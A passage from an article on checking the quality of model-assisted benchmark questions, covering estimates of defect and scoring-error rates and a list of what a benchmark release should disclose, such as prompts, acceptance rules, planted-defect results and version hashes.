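With a sensitivity of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 1% would imply that 3.4% of the questions are defective, and a rate of 3% would imply 0.9%. Testing with planted defects and controls would show which estimate is closer.

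Another of the team's checks suggests that few of the flagged questions have wrong keys. When GPT-6 Sol answered the questions with the whole history in view, it matched the key 99% of the time. If all the flagged keys had been wrong, it would probably have matched no more than about 96%. Some flagged questions may still be ambiguous, with a key that a strong model can guess. The team also rechecked the scoring and found that the rules had wrongly rejected 0.26% of answers and wrongly accepted 0.04%. They say that such checks bound the remaining flaws rather than remove them. That is fair for the scoring, but bounding the flaws in the questions would require knowing what share of flawed questions the checks miss.

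### What a release should disclose

Most of what users need is already in a well-kept log. A release should include:

- the number of drafts, and how many the loop accepted, edited and discarded in each round, with any topics lost along the way
- the models, settings and prompts behind each role, and which parts of an item each one could see
- the acceptance rule, with any changes made to it during the project
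- the number of edits to each item and any flag it still carries, with the earlier versions if they can be public
- the results for planted defects and controls, as counts for each type of defect
- how the builder drew the human sample, who reviewed it, what each reviewer decided before any discussion, and how many defects they found in each group
- known or suspected defects that remain, as Zhai and colleagues recorded for the HLE items they couldn't settle
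- a version number, a hash of each item and a public list of changes, so that others can tell which version a score refers to
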